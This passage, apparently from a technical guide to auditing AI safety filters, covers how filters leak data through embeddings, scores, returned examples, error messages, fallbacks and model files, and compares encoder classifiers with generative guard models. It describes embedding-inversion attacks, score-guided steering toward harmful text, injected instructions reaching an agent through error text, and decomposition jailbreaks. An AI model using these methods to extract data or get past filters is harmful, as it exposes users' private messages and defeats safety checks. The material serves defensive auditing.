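The proof in the last section covers the string that the filter's final lines return, but a filter in production often sends out more than that. Suppose the example chatbot's filter runs as a separate service, and its developers have added fields to the reply over the years to help with debugging. The reply to one message might look like this:

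```
{
  "label": "block",
  "score": 0.94,
  "embedding": [0.021, -0.113, 0.058, ...],
  "nearest_match": "(text of a stored harmful example)",
  "explanation": "(a sentence written by a language model)"
}
```

The label still comes from the designer's list, but the output guarantee doesn't cover the other four fields. Data can also leave through error messages, log files and network connections, which no reply format covers. An auditor has to find all of these routes and work out what each can carry, how to detect a leak through it and how to close it.

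Reading the code finds most of the outputs other than the label. A canary test helps find the rest. The auditor sends a message containing a random string found nowhere else, then searches every reply, log and error report for that string. Finding it shows that some part of the system repeats its input. Not finding it is weaker evidence that the message stays inside the filter, because some errors are rare and an embedding can carry a message without containing any of its characters.

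### Turning an embedding back into text

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding. Early attempts recovered words but not whole sentences. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), Song and Raghunathan recovered 50–70% of a sentence's words in 2020.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) went much further with an attack called Vec2Text. The attacker needs the embedding and query access to the encoder that produced it, meaning they can submit any text and see its embedding. They first embed millions of texts and train a language model to reconstruct a text from its embedding. The model's first guess is rarely right, so the attacker embeds that guess. A second model, the corrector, uses the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings to write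 a better guess. The attacker repeats this correction many times and can recognize success when the embeddings match, because two different texts almost never have the same embedding.

Morris and colleagues tested their attack on 32-token texts, about two dozen words each, using the open encoder GTR-base. The first guess never matched the text exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, the attack recovered 40.6% of the texts exactly, or 92% when it kept several candidates in each round.

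Longer texts are harder to recover exactly. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the best attack exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. But an attacker can learn a lot from inexact reconstructions too. The 81-token reconstructions scored 84 out of 100 on token F1, which measures how many words two texts share. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, the attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' and doctors' full names. An earlier team had invented these names to replace the real ones.

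Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment with the published models and got 94%. They also tried to recover leaked passwords from embeddings, although passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture. One of the two inversion models recovered none. The other recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium and 4% of the hard, so embeddings can retain spelling as well as topic. This matters for a chatbot because users sometimes paste passwords into messages.

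For newer commercial encoders, the best evidence is *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), which used texts of 60 to 80 characters, the length of a short chat message. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Vec2Text recovered 24.5% of general instructions, 47.4% of health-related instructions and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. Stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have raised the health figure, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack would guess right without the embedding. But they allowed only five rounds of correction and one candidate per round, so an attacker who used more of either could do better.

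### How much access the attacker needs

Vec2Text requires a lot of preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and 5 million data samples, and presents a method that works with a few. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require training a model for each encoder. An ordinary language model proposes continuations of a text, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. Inverting a web passage took about 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

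The results are less accurate than Vec2Text's, with token F1 between 50 and 60 on 32-token passages. The reconstruction of one email congratulating a colleague on a promotion was ungrammatical but included the promotion and the new job title. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstructed email leaked any information about the original. With every encoder, GPT-4 classified over 80% of them as leaking information. A reconstruction could pass this test just by getting the topic right, but the topic of a confidential message may itself be secret.

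Keeping an encoder private so that attackers cannot query it gives its embeddings only limited protection, as Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate a collection of embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one. It needs no examples of the same text embedded by both encoders, because different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. The attacker can then run an existing inversion attack on the translated embeddings. For the best pair of encoders, this revealed information about 80% of the emails in a sample of 50, with GPT-4o used to judge whether information had leaked.

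The method needs many embeddings. Jha and colleagues usually trained it on a million from each encoder. In one test, 50,000 from the unknown encoder worked almost as well, but 10,000 gave translations only somewhat better than random. The example chatbot's filter computes a million embeddings a day, so a single day's leak would be enough.

| Attack | Text | What it recovered | What the attacker needs besides the embedding |
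|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92% exactly | Queries to the encoder and millions of training texts |
| Morris and colleagues, text-embedding-ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8% exactly | The same |
| Elaasar and Lopes, text-embedding-3-small | General instructions, 60–80 characters | 24.5% exactly | The same |
| Zhang and colleagues, four encoders | First 32 tokens of emails | Some information from over 80% | Queries to the encoder |
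| Jha and colleagues, unknown encoder | Emails | Some information from up to 80% | Tens of thousands of other embeddings from the same encoder |

All of these experiments used general-purpose encoders. Fine-tuning an encoder to separate "allow" from "block" might make it discard more of a message's wording, but a designer would have to test that before relying on it. A filter that returns each token's separate list of numbers, before pooling, could also expose the text. *ctELM* (2026) cites work by Kugler and colleagues that recovered text from BERT's token lists.

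### Noise and rounding are weak protection

A designer who wants to keep the embedding field could make its numbers less precise. Morris and colleagues added random noise to each entry, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Search quality fell by about 2%, while the attack's BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences, fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues rounded each entry to 8 bits. On one dataset, this cut the BLEU score from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100 and left search quality unchanged. On another, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

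Both defences faced an attack trained on clean embeddings, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the clean embedding from the noisy one, then inverted the estimate. The attacker only needs to query the noisy encoder and never sees a clean embedding. At the same noise level as before, the attack scored 49 on BLEU with GTR-base. Vec2Text scored 19 when trained directly on noisy embeddings and 63 when there was no noise.

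On a set of toxic prompts, the new attack scored 72 on embeddings with added noise, compared with 81 for Vec2Text on embeddings without it. A safety filter's store of harmful examples contains this kind of text, so deleting the texts and keeping only their embeddings, even noisy ones, doesn't make the store safe to publish. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on rounding, so the existing figures show only that rounding stops an attacker who hasn't adapted to it.

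*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defence, which multiplies embeddings by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number and the encoder's embeddings all have length 1, an attacker can undo the scaling by dividing each embedding by its length.

The simplest remedy for a safety filter is to remove the embedding field from its output. A search engine has to compare embeddings, but the software that receives a filter's verdict doesn't need them. If the filter stores embeddings internally, the operator should protect them as carefully as the messages, a precaution Morris and colleagues also recommend.

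### Cloudflare's rule for embedding models

AI Gateway, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, sits between applications and AI models, and its Guardrails feature can check the traffic. Guardrails evaluates both prompts and responses for models that generate text, but only prompts for embedding models. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, this is because an embedding model's response consists of numbers that are "not meaningful for moderation". A version of the page from August 2026 still included this rule.

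Not checking embeddings is sensible as a moderation rule. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* explains that the checks run on Llama Guard, which reads text and cannot interpret an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Checking the embedding would also add little, because it is computed from the prompt, and a perfect inversion would return text that Guardrails has already evaluated.

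Researchers who study inversion are concerned with confidentiality instead. A message that contains a patient's name can pass every moderation check and still do damage if a stranger recovers it from a leaked embedding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing the embeddings of a confidential document is the same as sharing the document. For long texts, this goes beyond the evidence, since most of the wording can be lost. It is still a reasonable rule for handling embeddings because nobody knows in advance which details can be recovered.

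So Cloudflare is right that an embedding needs no content filter, though it does need access control, as the researchers say. But Cloudflare's reasoning applies only to embeddings of the caller's own prompt. If a filter returned the embedding of a stored harmful example, the caller would receive information about a text they didn't write and that checks on their prompt didn't cover.

Cloudflare's handling of unknown models is harder to defend, because an unknown model could be a language model that writes anything. When the gateway can't determine a model's type, it evaluates the prompt and lets the response through. Cloudflare's *usage considerations* confirms that it does this whether or not the response is streamed. Someone auditing a filter should treat an output of unknown type as free text until they have confirmed from the code that it isn't.

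### Text that comes back with the label

A filter that compares messages with stored examples can easily return the closest example. Developers find this useful because it shows why the filter blocked a message. But if the stored examples include detailed harmful requests or replies, a user can send a vague message on the same subject and receive detailed harmful text that the filter didn't generate.

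The output guarantee doesn't prevent a filter from returning a stored example along with the label. If the filter has 10,000 stored examples, its possible outputs still form a finite list, and someone who already knows the list learns at most 13.3 bits from which example is returned. But a user who doesn't know the list receives a whole text that nobody approved for release. The fix is to return only the label and write the example's ID to an internal log, where an authorised developer can look it up.

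Returned examples can also reveal which encoder the filter uses, and knowing the encoder makes inversion much easier. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) studies search systems that return documents without rankings or similarity scores. The attacker sends queries such as random strings, runs the same queries through a list of candidate encoders, and eliminates each candidate that would have returned different documents. This requires a copy of the document collection and a list that includes the right encoder. A filter whose examples come from a public dataset of harmful prompts could meet both conditions.

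Text can also leave the filter through error messages, which often quote the input that caused a problem, as in "could not parse: …". A person who reads an error message about their own input learns nothing new from the quote. The danger is greater when the filter protects an agent. If the filter blocks a web page that contains a prompt injection, and the error message quotes the injected instruction, an agent that reads the message receives the instruction despite the block.

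The designer can prevent this by catching every error inside the filter and returning a fixed label:

```
try:
    score = model(text)
    result = "allow" if score <= threshold else "block"
except Exception:
    result = "block"
return result
```

This code never uses the error's text, so it can't pass that text on. The code can't return a label if the operating system stops the whole program, so the calling software still needs its own rule for a missing label. The model's own code may also write the input to a log before the error occurs. Logs need a separate search for the canary string, and limits on who can read them and for how long.

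Some products deliberately repeat part of the input. Oracle's *Guradrails for OCI Generative AI* describes a detector for personal information, such as names and telephone numbers, that returns the detected text with its label, its position and a confidence score. The caller already has the message, so it could find the passage and black it out using only the position and length. A 2,000-character message has about 2 million possible passages, so a position and length carry about 21 bits, whereas the copied text could contain the whole message. Any log that records the result also holds a second copy of the personal information.

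Explanations written by a language model are a problem because the model has read the message and can repeat it, follow instructions in it or add to it. A designer who wants to give users a reason can instead write one sentence for each label in advance, such as "This message was blocked because it appears to ask for help with a weapon," and have the code select the sentence that matches the label. An explanation that lists the words that most influenced the score also repeats part of the message, even though no language model is involved.

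An auditor is most likely to miss a fallback route. A designer may send hard cases, those that score in a band near the threshold, to a language model for a second opinion. Suppose that 2% of the example chatbot's messages fall in this band. The language model then decides 20,000 cases a day, but the filter looks like an embedding classifier in 98% of tests. If the code returns the language model's answer without checking it, the filter as a whole has no output guarantee. An attacker can also aim for the band by adjusting a message until the reply takes noticeably longer.

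To find fallbacks, the auditor has to trace every path through the code, including the paths for timeouts, unsupported languages and messages that are too long. The remedy is to have the code restrict the language model to the same labels, as in the last section.

### How a score can steer a generator

Someone who can obtain the filter's scores for texts of their choice can use them to steer a language model towards the texts that the filter was built to block, even though each score carries just under 30 bits and contains no words.

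Bayes' rule shows why. Let p(text) be the probability that a language model writes a particular text, and let p(harmful | text) be the filter's score, read as the probability that the text is harmful. Then

p(text | harmful) = p(text) × p(harmful | text) / p(harmful)

The denominator is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect how the texts compare with one another:

p(text | harmful) ∝ p(text) × p(harmful | text)

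where ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side describes a generator that writes only harmful text. The right side shows how to build one from two separate parts, an ordinary language model that proposes texts and a filter that scores them.

Suppose a language model can write only three texts, with the probabilities shown here:

| Text | Language model's probability | Filter's score | Product | Probability after steering |
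|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 5% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 48% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 48% |

The probability of text C rose from 1 in 100 to almost 1 in 2. The filter supplied only the numbers in the third column and wrote none of the text. The result is exact only if the score is an accurate probability, but a score that only ranks texts in roughly the right order would still push the generator in the same direction.

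Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They controlled the topic and sentiment of its text with small classifiers, some with only a single layer, without retraining GPT-2. They also used a toxicity classifier to make its text less toxic. The same classifier can make the text more toxic if the generator is steered toward high toxicity scores instead of low ones, with no other change.

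Their method needs the classifier's internal workings as well as its scores. Morris and colleagues point out that most methods of this kind calculate how the score would respond to small changes, which requires the weights. Zhang and colleagues show with their inversion attack that scores alone can also steer a language model. The attacker only sends queries and uses similarity to the target embedding in place of the harm score.

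A case from drug discovery shows how serious the consequences could be. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) describe how their company combined a program that proposed molecules with a model that predicted toxicity. The company normally used the predictions to steer the program away from toxic molecules. For a conference on the misuse of science, the team reversed this preference. Within hours, the program had proposed tens of thousands of molecules that the model rated as highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents. The team made none of them, so the ratings of the new molecules remained predictions.

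The toxicity predictor couldn't propose a molecule, just as an embedding classifier can't write a sentence. But the predictor estimated a physical property, whereas a typical safety filter estimates how much a text resembles its training examples. The filter would give a high score to instructions that look dangerous but are nonsense, so using its score to guide a search mostly finds texts that sound harmful.

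How much a classifier's scores help an attacker depends on how its training texts were labelled, which the designer controls. If experts labelled them by whether the instructions would work, the classifier would contain some of their knowledge, and its scores would guide an attacker far better than those of a classifier that only recognises the subject. It would therefore need much tighter protection.

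Access to a filter's weights could also expose its training data. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, describes an attack called Text Revealer that uses a classifier to steer GPT-2 towards reconstructing the classifier's training texts. A company that trains a filter on private messages or detailed harmful material should consider this risk before publishing the weights.

Returning only the label removes most of the help that the filter's output gives an attacker. The attacker can still generate random texts and keep those the filter blocks, but if it blocks one in 1,000, each success takes about 1,000 attempts, and the attacker can't tell how close a failed attempt came. Hiding the score also makes it harder to search for harmful messages that the filter allows. If the calling software needs more detail, the filter can return a few broad bands such as "low", "medium" and "high".

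Hiding a filter's scores does little if its weights are public and the operator uses it unchanged. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, for example, and compute its scores.

### What the model file can do

Telling an auditor that a filter is "only an encoder" doesn't establish that it is safe, because the term describes how the network processes its input and doesn't determine what it can output.

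BERT's developers hid some of the tokens in a text and trained the network to predict them from the tokens on both sides. BERT makes these predictions with a word-prediction head, the final part of the network, which computes a logit for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A safety filter built on BERT uses a classification head instead, but the checkpoint, the file of saved weights that the designer started from, may still contain the word-prediction head.

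Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, used this head to generate sentences. They repeatedly blanked out one position and drew a replacement from BERT's predictions until the sentence settled. BERT's sentences were more varied but slightly worse than those of a language model that writes from left to right.

In 2019 this was mostly a curiosity, but masked diffusion language models have since turned the same idea into a practical way to generate text. Like BERT, they use a network that looks at the tokens on both sides of each position. *Efficient Diffusion LLMs via Temporal-Spatial Parallel Decoding and Confidence Extrapolation* (2026) describes how they are trained and how they generate text. In training, developers blank out each token with a probability that can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the network also learns to start from nothing but blanks. To write a reply,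 the software puts a row of blanks after the prompt, and the network predicts a token for every position at once. The software then blanks out the least confident predictions and runs the network again, leaving fewer blanks each round until the reply is complete.

*Plan, Verify and Fill* (2026) describes a variant that fills in a position as soon as the network's confidence passes a threshold. According to *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), refining all positions together may make the text more coherent, but it takes many rounds, which limits the speed. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a large model of this kind, LLaDA2.0, which has 100 billion parameters.

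A BERT-style filter and a masked diffusion model can have very similar networks. They differ in their training, their output head and the code that runs them. An auditor should therefore list the outputs that the running program computes, rather than rely on the word "encoder". A two-label filter should produce two logits per message. An output with tens of thousands of entries per position comes from a word-prediction head.

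Deleting the head from the file is a sensible precaution against someone switching it on by mistake, but it is less effective against someone who steals the file. BERT uses one large table both to read tokens and to predict them, so most of the head's weights remain in the part of the network that the filter needs. A thief could retrain the missing piece. The running filter's output guarantee holds with or without the deletion.

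A model file that contains a program is a more direct threat. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save neural networks, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. When loaded, a malicious file could install code that sends every later message to an outside server, or replace the function that returns the label. In the second case the proof fails, because the computer no longer runs the code that the auditor read.

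The designer can keep code out of the weights file by using a format such as safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and their names. Some models also come with their own Python code, and the loading software should refuse to run it unless someone has reviewed it. The operator can record a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and check the file against it at every start. Running the filter without network access limits the damage if all these measures fail. An attacker who tampers with a safetensors file can still corrupt the weights and cause wrong labels, but can't add a new output.

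### The audit for the example chatbot

The table shows these checks applied to the example chatbot's filter, assuming embeddings of 768 numbers, 10,000 stored harmful examples and a fallback that handles 2% of messages. After the fixes, the filter's reply contains only the label. The audit covers one version of the filter, so any change to the code or the model file requires a new audit.

| Route | What it can carry | How a leak shows | What closes it |
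|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Much of a short message, including names and passwords | A long list of numbers in a reply, log or cache | Remove the field, and protect stored embeddings like the messages |
| Score | Guidance for steering a generator | A decimal number in the reply | Return only the label, or a few broad bands |
| Nearest match | The full text of one of 10,000 harmful examples | Text in the reply that the sender didn't write | Return only the label, and log the example's ID |
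| Error message | Any part of the message, including an injected instruction | The canary string in an error report | Catch every error and return "block" |
| Explanation | Any text | Wording that varies between messages with the same label | One sentence per label, written in advance |
| Fallback to a language model | Any text, for 20,000 messages a day | Slow replies, or answers outside the label set | Restrict the model's answer to the labels in code |
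| Logs | Every message in full | The canary string in a log file | Log only what is needed, limit access and delete on schedule |
| Word-prediction head | Any text, if someone runs it | An output with about 30,000 entries per position | Delete the head and compute only two logits |
| Code in the model file | Anything the filter's process can read | Network or file activity while the model loads | Use a numbers-only format, check the hash and block network access |

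## Choosing between an embedding classifier and a generative guard model

Once code restricts a generative guard model to a fixed label set, the guard has the same output guarantee as an embedding classifier. The choice between them depends on how often each labels text correctly, what it costs to run, and what else the operator needs from it. Most published comparisons come from people who built one of the filters they tested, so the details of each test matter.

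### Accuracy

Precision is the share of blocked texts that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter blocks, or 1 minus the false negative rate. Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 scores from different tests aren't comparable, because F1 depends on what share of the test items are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful texts and blocks 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 if half the texts are harmful, but only 0.63 if 5% are.

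*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders with language models on the same items. The researchers work at the consultancy PwC and trained both encoders they tested. These encoders belong to the recent Ettin family and have 150 million and 400 million parameters.

For training data, Jeon and colleagues sent 9,968 prompts to 16 language models and collected 563,216 prompt-reply pairs. Seven language models voted on whether each reply was harmful, and the majority vote became the label. These judges often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Jeon and colleagues put all replies to the same prompt in either the training set or the validation set, so that an encoder couldn't score well by memorizing prompts.

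The final test used 1,400 prompts from two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, that weren't in the encoders' training data. Four newer language models answered each prompt under four styles of attack and two settings, which gave 42,899 items after failed runs were excluded. The approximate false positive rates in the table are calculated from the precision, recall and share of flagged items that Jeon and colleagues report.

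| Filter | What it is | False negative rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions | 20.8% | about 1% | 0.767 |
| SorryBench judge | GPT-4o-mini with instructions | 11.2% | about 3% | 0.706 |
| JailbreakBench judge | Llama 3.3 70B with instructions | 49.3% | about 1% | 0.615 |
| Ettin 150M | Fine-tuned encoder | 42.2% | about 2% | 0.547 |
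| Ettin 400M | Fine-tuned encoder | 14.6% | about 10% | 0.449 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Generative guard model | 65.8% | about 2% | 0.385 |
| Claude judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 with instructions | 0.6% | about 21% | 0.319 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Generative guard model | 55.3% | about 7% | 0.309 |

The smaller encoder and Llama Guard 4 are the easiest to compare because both block about 2% of harmless items. The encoder misses 42.2% of harmful items, while Llama Guard 4 misses 65.8%. The larger encoder misses 14.6%, partly because it blocks more harmless items (one in ten). The SorryBench judge misses fewer harmful items than the larger encoder and blocks about a third as many harmless ones. In this test, the encoders did better than the dedicated guard models but worse than the best general-purpose language models.

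However, the reported results are inconsistent with how Jeon and colleagues describe the holdout labels. They write that the labels describe the prompts and that nobody labelled the replies. Both benchmarks consist mainly of prompts meant to elicit harmful replies, so prompt labels would make most of the 42,899 items harmful, but the results imply that only 4 to 5% are. For example, the AILuminate judge flagged 5.1% of items and was right about 74.3% of those, so it correctly flagged 3.8% of all items. Its recall was 79.2%, so harmful items must make up about 4.8% of the total.

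So the labels seem to describe the replies after all, but the paper doesn't explain where they came from. A judge that resembles the source of the labels would rank higher for that reason alone. The AILuminate and JailbreakBench judges already follow the evaluation methods of the two benchmarks that supplied the prompts.

Jeon and colleagues also tested the encoders on only the items where the judges strongly agreed. The F1 scores rose to 0.800 for the smaller encoder and 0.894 for the larger one, which they take as a sign that noisy labels had lowered the earlier scores. But items that judges agree on are also easier, so the scores would probably have risen even with perfect labels.

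*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers built a probe called SIREN on each of four language models and compared it with generative guards that other developers had fine-tuned from the same models. With Qwen3-4B as the base, SIREN's average F1 across seven benchmarks was 86.7 out of 100 and the guard's was 83.4. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 86.3 and 77.0. SIREN had an advantage because it was trained on the training portions of those benchmarks. But it also did better on a benchmark it hadn't seen in training, so there is little sign that a guard gains accuracy by writing its verdict in words.

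### Frozen embeddings

Training only a small classifier on a frozen encoder takes less compute than fine-tuning, but the published results vary widely. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on 384-number embeddings from a frozen model with 33 million parameters. The best classifier, which combines many small decision trees, had 95.9% recall and 95.2% precision. Logistic regression had 94.7% recall and 93.6% precision.

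Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, got much lower scores with off-the-shelf embeddings. They fitted one model to predict how token embeddings change through a safe text and another for unsafe texts, then labelled each new text by which model predicted it better. Their best F1 on the Aegis 2.0 benchmark was 77.0, compared with the 86.8 they cite for a guard model fine-tuned on that benchmark's training data.

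The two studies used different methods, but the Reflex-Guard test was probably also easier. All of its harmless prompts came from one source and all of its harmful prompts from four others. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising each source's style, which wouldn't help on a real chatbot, where harmful and harmless messages come from the same users.

Another result in the paper needs checking before anyone relies on it. At the default threshold of 0.25, the best classifier caught none of 60 prompts that presented harmful requests in a respectable setting. At 0.03 it caught all 60, and Ahmed and colleagues report no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts. But the classifier's 95.2% precision at 0.25 means it was already blocking some harmless prompts, and lowering the threshold can't unblock them.

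### GLiGuard

GLiGuard is a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder that takes its list of labels as part of the input. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe and test it in *GLiGuard*; they work at Fastino Labs, which built it. It can do four tasks at once: label a text safe or unsafe, detect whether a reply is a refusal, assign any of 14 harm categories, and identify any of 11 strategies for getting round a model's safety training.

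The software writes the tasks and their labels as a sequence of tokens, with a special marker before each label, then adds a separator and the text to be judged. The encoder processes the whole sequence in one pass, and every position can draw on every other, so the numbers it computes at each label's marker depend on both the label and the text. A small network then turns each marker's numbers into a logit.

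If only one label can apply, as with "safe" and "unsafe", softmax converts the logits into probabilities and the code picks the label with the higher one. If several labels can apply, as with harm categories, the code converts each logit separately into a score between 0 and 1 and selects every label with a score of at least 0.5. Fixed rules then combine the results.

Suppose the logits are 2 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", which gives "safe" a probability of 0.73. If the logit for the "violence" category is 0.4, its probability is 0.60, so the code selects that category too. Any selected harm category overrides a "safe" label, so the final verdict is "unsafe".

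Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with six generative guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters. On five benchmarks of prompts, GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7, while the best guard, PolyGuard, scored 89.4. On four benchmarks of replies, GLiGuard scored 82.7, second to Qwen3Guard at 84.1. Llama Guard 4 scored 82.5 on prompts and 70.8 on replies.

Some benchmarks have large gaps that the averages don't show. On replies from XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless requests that sound harmful, GLiGuard scored 74.3 and the best guard 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the override rule because it gave the best average on these same benchmarks, so the reported scores are slightly too favourable. Without the rule, the prompt average was 87.0.

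Some of GLiGuard's errors show why XSTest is difficult. It labelled a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate, and a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content. In other cases, the benchmark's own label was wrong. XSTest labels a request to find a hit man as safe and a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number as unsafe. Labels like these also affect the other guards' scores, so a gap of 1.7 points between two filters may not mean much.

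### Speed and cost

Jeon and colleagues timed their filters on a machine with eight graphics processors. The median latency for texts in batches of eight was 3.6 milliseconds for the smaller encoder and 718 for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. The 3.6 milliseconds appears to be the batch time divided by eight, because the encoder handled about 245 texts a second, or one every 4 milliseconds. The single-text figures, 15.7 milliseconds for the encoder and 917 for Llama Guard 4, are a better guide for messages that arrive alone.

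The example chatbot receives about 12 messages a second. At 1.31 texts a second per machine, Llama Guard 4 would need nine machines. Each costs $22.03 an hour, so the filter would cost about $4,800 a day. One of these machines running the encoder could handle about 20 times the chatbot's traffic for $530 a day, and a much smaller machine would probably be enough.

Zaratiana and colleagues found a smaller but still large speed difference on one newer graphics processor. For texts of 64 tokens, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. At 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. The researchers ran the generative guards with a general-purpose software library, so an operator could probably narrow the gap by using software designed to serve many users at once.

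Much of a generative guard's delay comes from writing the verdict. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 milliseconds on the short texts because it writes a single word, "Yes" or "No", whereas Qwen3Guard writes several lines. An operator who already uses a generative guard can save time by shortening its answer to one token.

Reflex-Guard is fast for a similar reason, but its abstract combines results from two classifiers. It reports a recall of 95.9% and a latency of 37.6 milliseconds. That latency is for the classifier with 95.8% recall, and it excludes some overheads. With those included, the classifier with 95.9% recall averaged about 70 milliseconds. Computing the embedding takes 35 milliseconds whichever classifier follows. Ahmed and colleagues took the latencies of rival filters from earlier reports instead of measuring them on the same hardware.

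Latency matters less when the filter can run alongside the language model. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, a guide for developers, recommends starting both at once and holding back the reply until the filter has finished. If the reply takes three seconds to write, a filter that takes 718 milliseconds adds no delay. The operator still pays for replies that the filter blocks, and an agent must wait for the filter to finish before it sends an email or spends money.

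### Length of text

Older encoders accept only short inputs, such as the 512 tokens of Prompt Guard 2, but newer ones accept far more. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) built filters on three recent encoders, two of which accept 8,192 tokens and one 4,096. Any of the three could scan in one pass the 2,000-token document that takes Prompt Guard 2 four scans. Both researchers work for Javelin, which develops the filters commercially. One of the embedding models that Akrout and colleagues tested accepts 32,768 tokens, so an operator with long documents no longer has to choose a generative guard.

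A filter that can take a long text as input may still miss a short harmful passage in it. If an encoder averages the vectors for 8,000 tokens into one embedding, a passage of 80 tokens contributes only 1% of the average. The passage also affects the vectors for other tokens, so its influence may be somewhat larger, but the average can still easily obscure it. In one of their designs, Datta and Rajasekar address this by training the filter to give some tokens more weight than others when it pools them.

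GLiGuard missed some harmful requests inside long fictional stories, even though it doesn't average the tokens. Zaratiana and colleagues suggest that the length and detail of the stories weakened the signal.

Generative guards also have trouble with long texts. OpenAI warns that language models become easier to manipulate as a conversation grows, because the added text dilutes their instructions. With either kind of filter, scanning a long document in overlapping segments is safer than scanning it in one pass.

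### Harm spread over several turns

An attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look innocent separately. This technique, called decomposition, was one of Jeon and colleagues' four attack styles. The language model answered the questions one at a time and then combined its answers, and the filters were given only the final question and reply. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of the harmful replies from decomposition, compared with 42.2% overall.

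Jeon and colleagues' results don't support their claim that this is a fundamental limitation of encoders. The larger encoder missed 11.6% of these replies, lower than its overall miss rate of 14.6%, while Llama Guard 4 missed 67.1%. The turns are missing because the operator doesn't give them to the filter. An encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens can read most conversations in full, if its training data included whole conversations.

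Reading the full conversation at every turn takes more compute. In a conversation with 20 turns of 200 tokens each, a filter that reads only the latest turn processes 4,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads everything at each turn processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000. Rereading is more practical with an encoder that needs little compute.

According to OpenAI, some customers give their guardrails only the latest message to avoid errors caused by long conversations. A filter used this way can't detect harm that builds up over several turns. One benchmark in the GLiGuard tests contains the message "Yes, that is the one", which annotators labelled unsafe because of the conversation around it, and a filter that receives only those words has no basis for that label.

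A prompt and its reply can also be harmful only in combination. Akrout and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a shop's chatbot to check on a missing parcel and receives a reply approving a $250 refund. Each message looks ordinary on its own, but the chatbot approved a refund that the customer hadn't asked for.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether it helps for a filter to read the prompt and reply together. Anthropic uses these filters to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system had one filter for prompts and another that read replies without the prompt. In the new system, a single "exchange classifier" checks each reply in the context of its prompt.

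Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one in 226,000, so the rate roughly halved. The counts are too small to prove much, because at the old rate 226,000 queries would produce about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The two systems also protected different Claude models. Reading both sides of the conversation together is still well justified, because a filter can't recognise a reply that is harmful only in context without that context.

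### Changing the policy

With a generative guard, an operator can put a rule change into effect the same day by rewriting the list of categories in the prompt. For example, a school might decide that its chatbot should discuss historical violence, or a bank might forbid investment advice.

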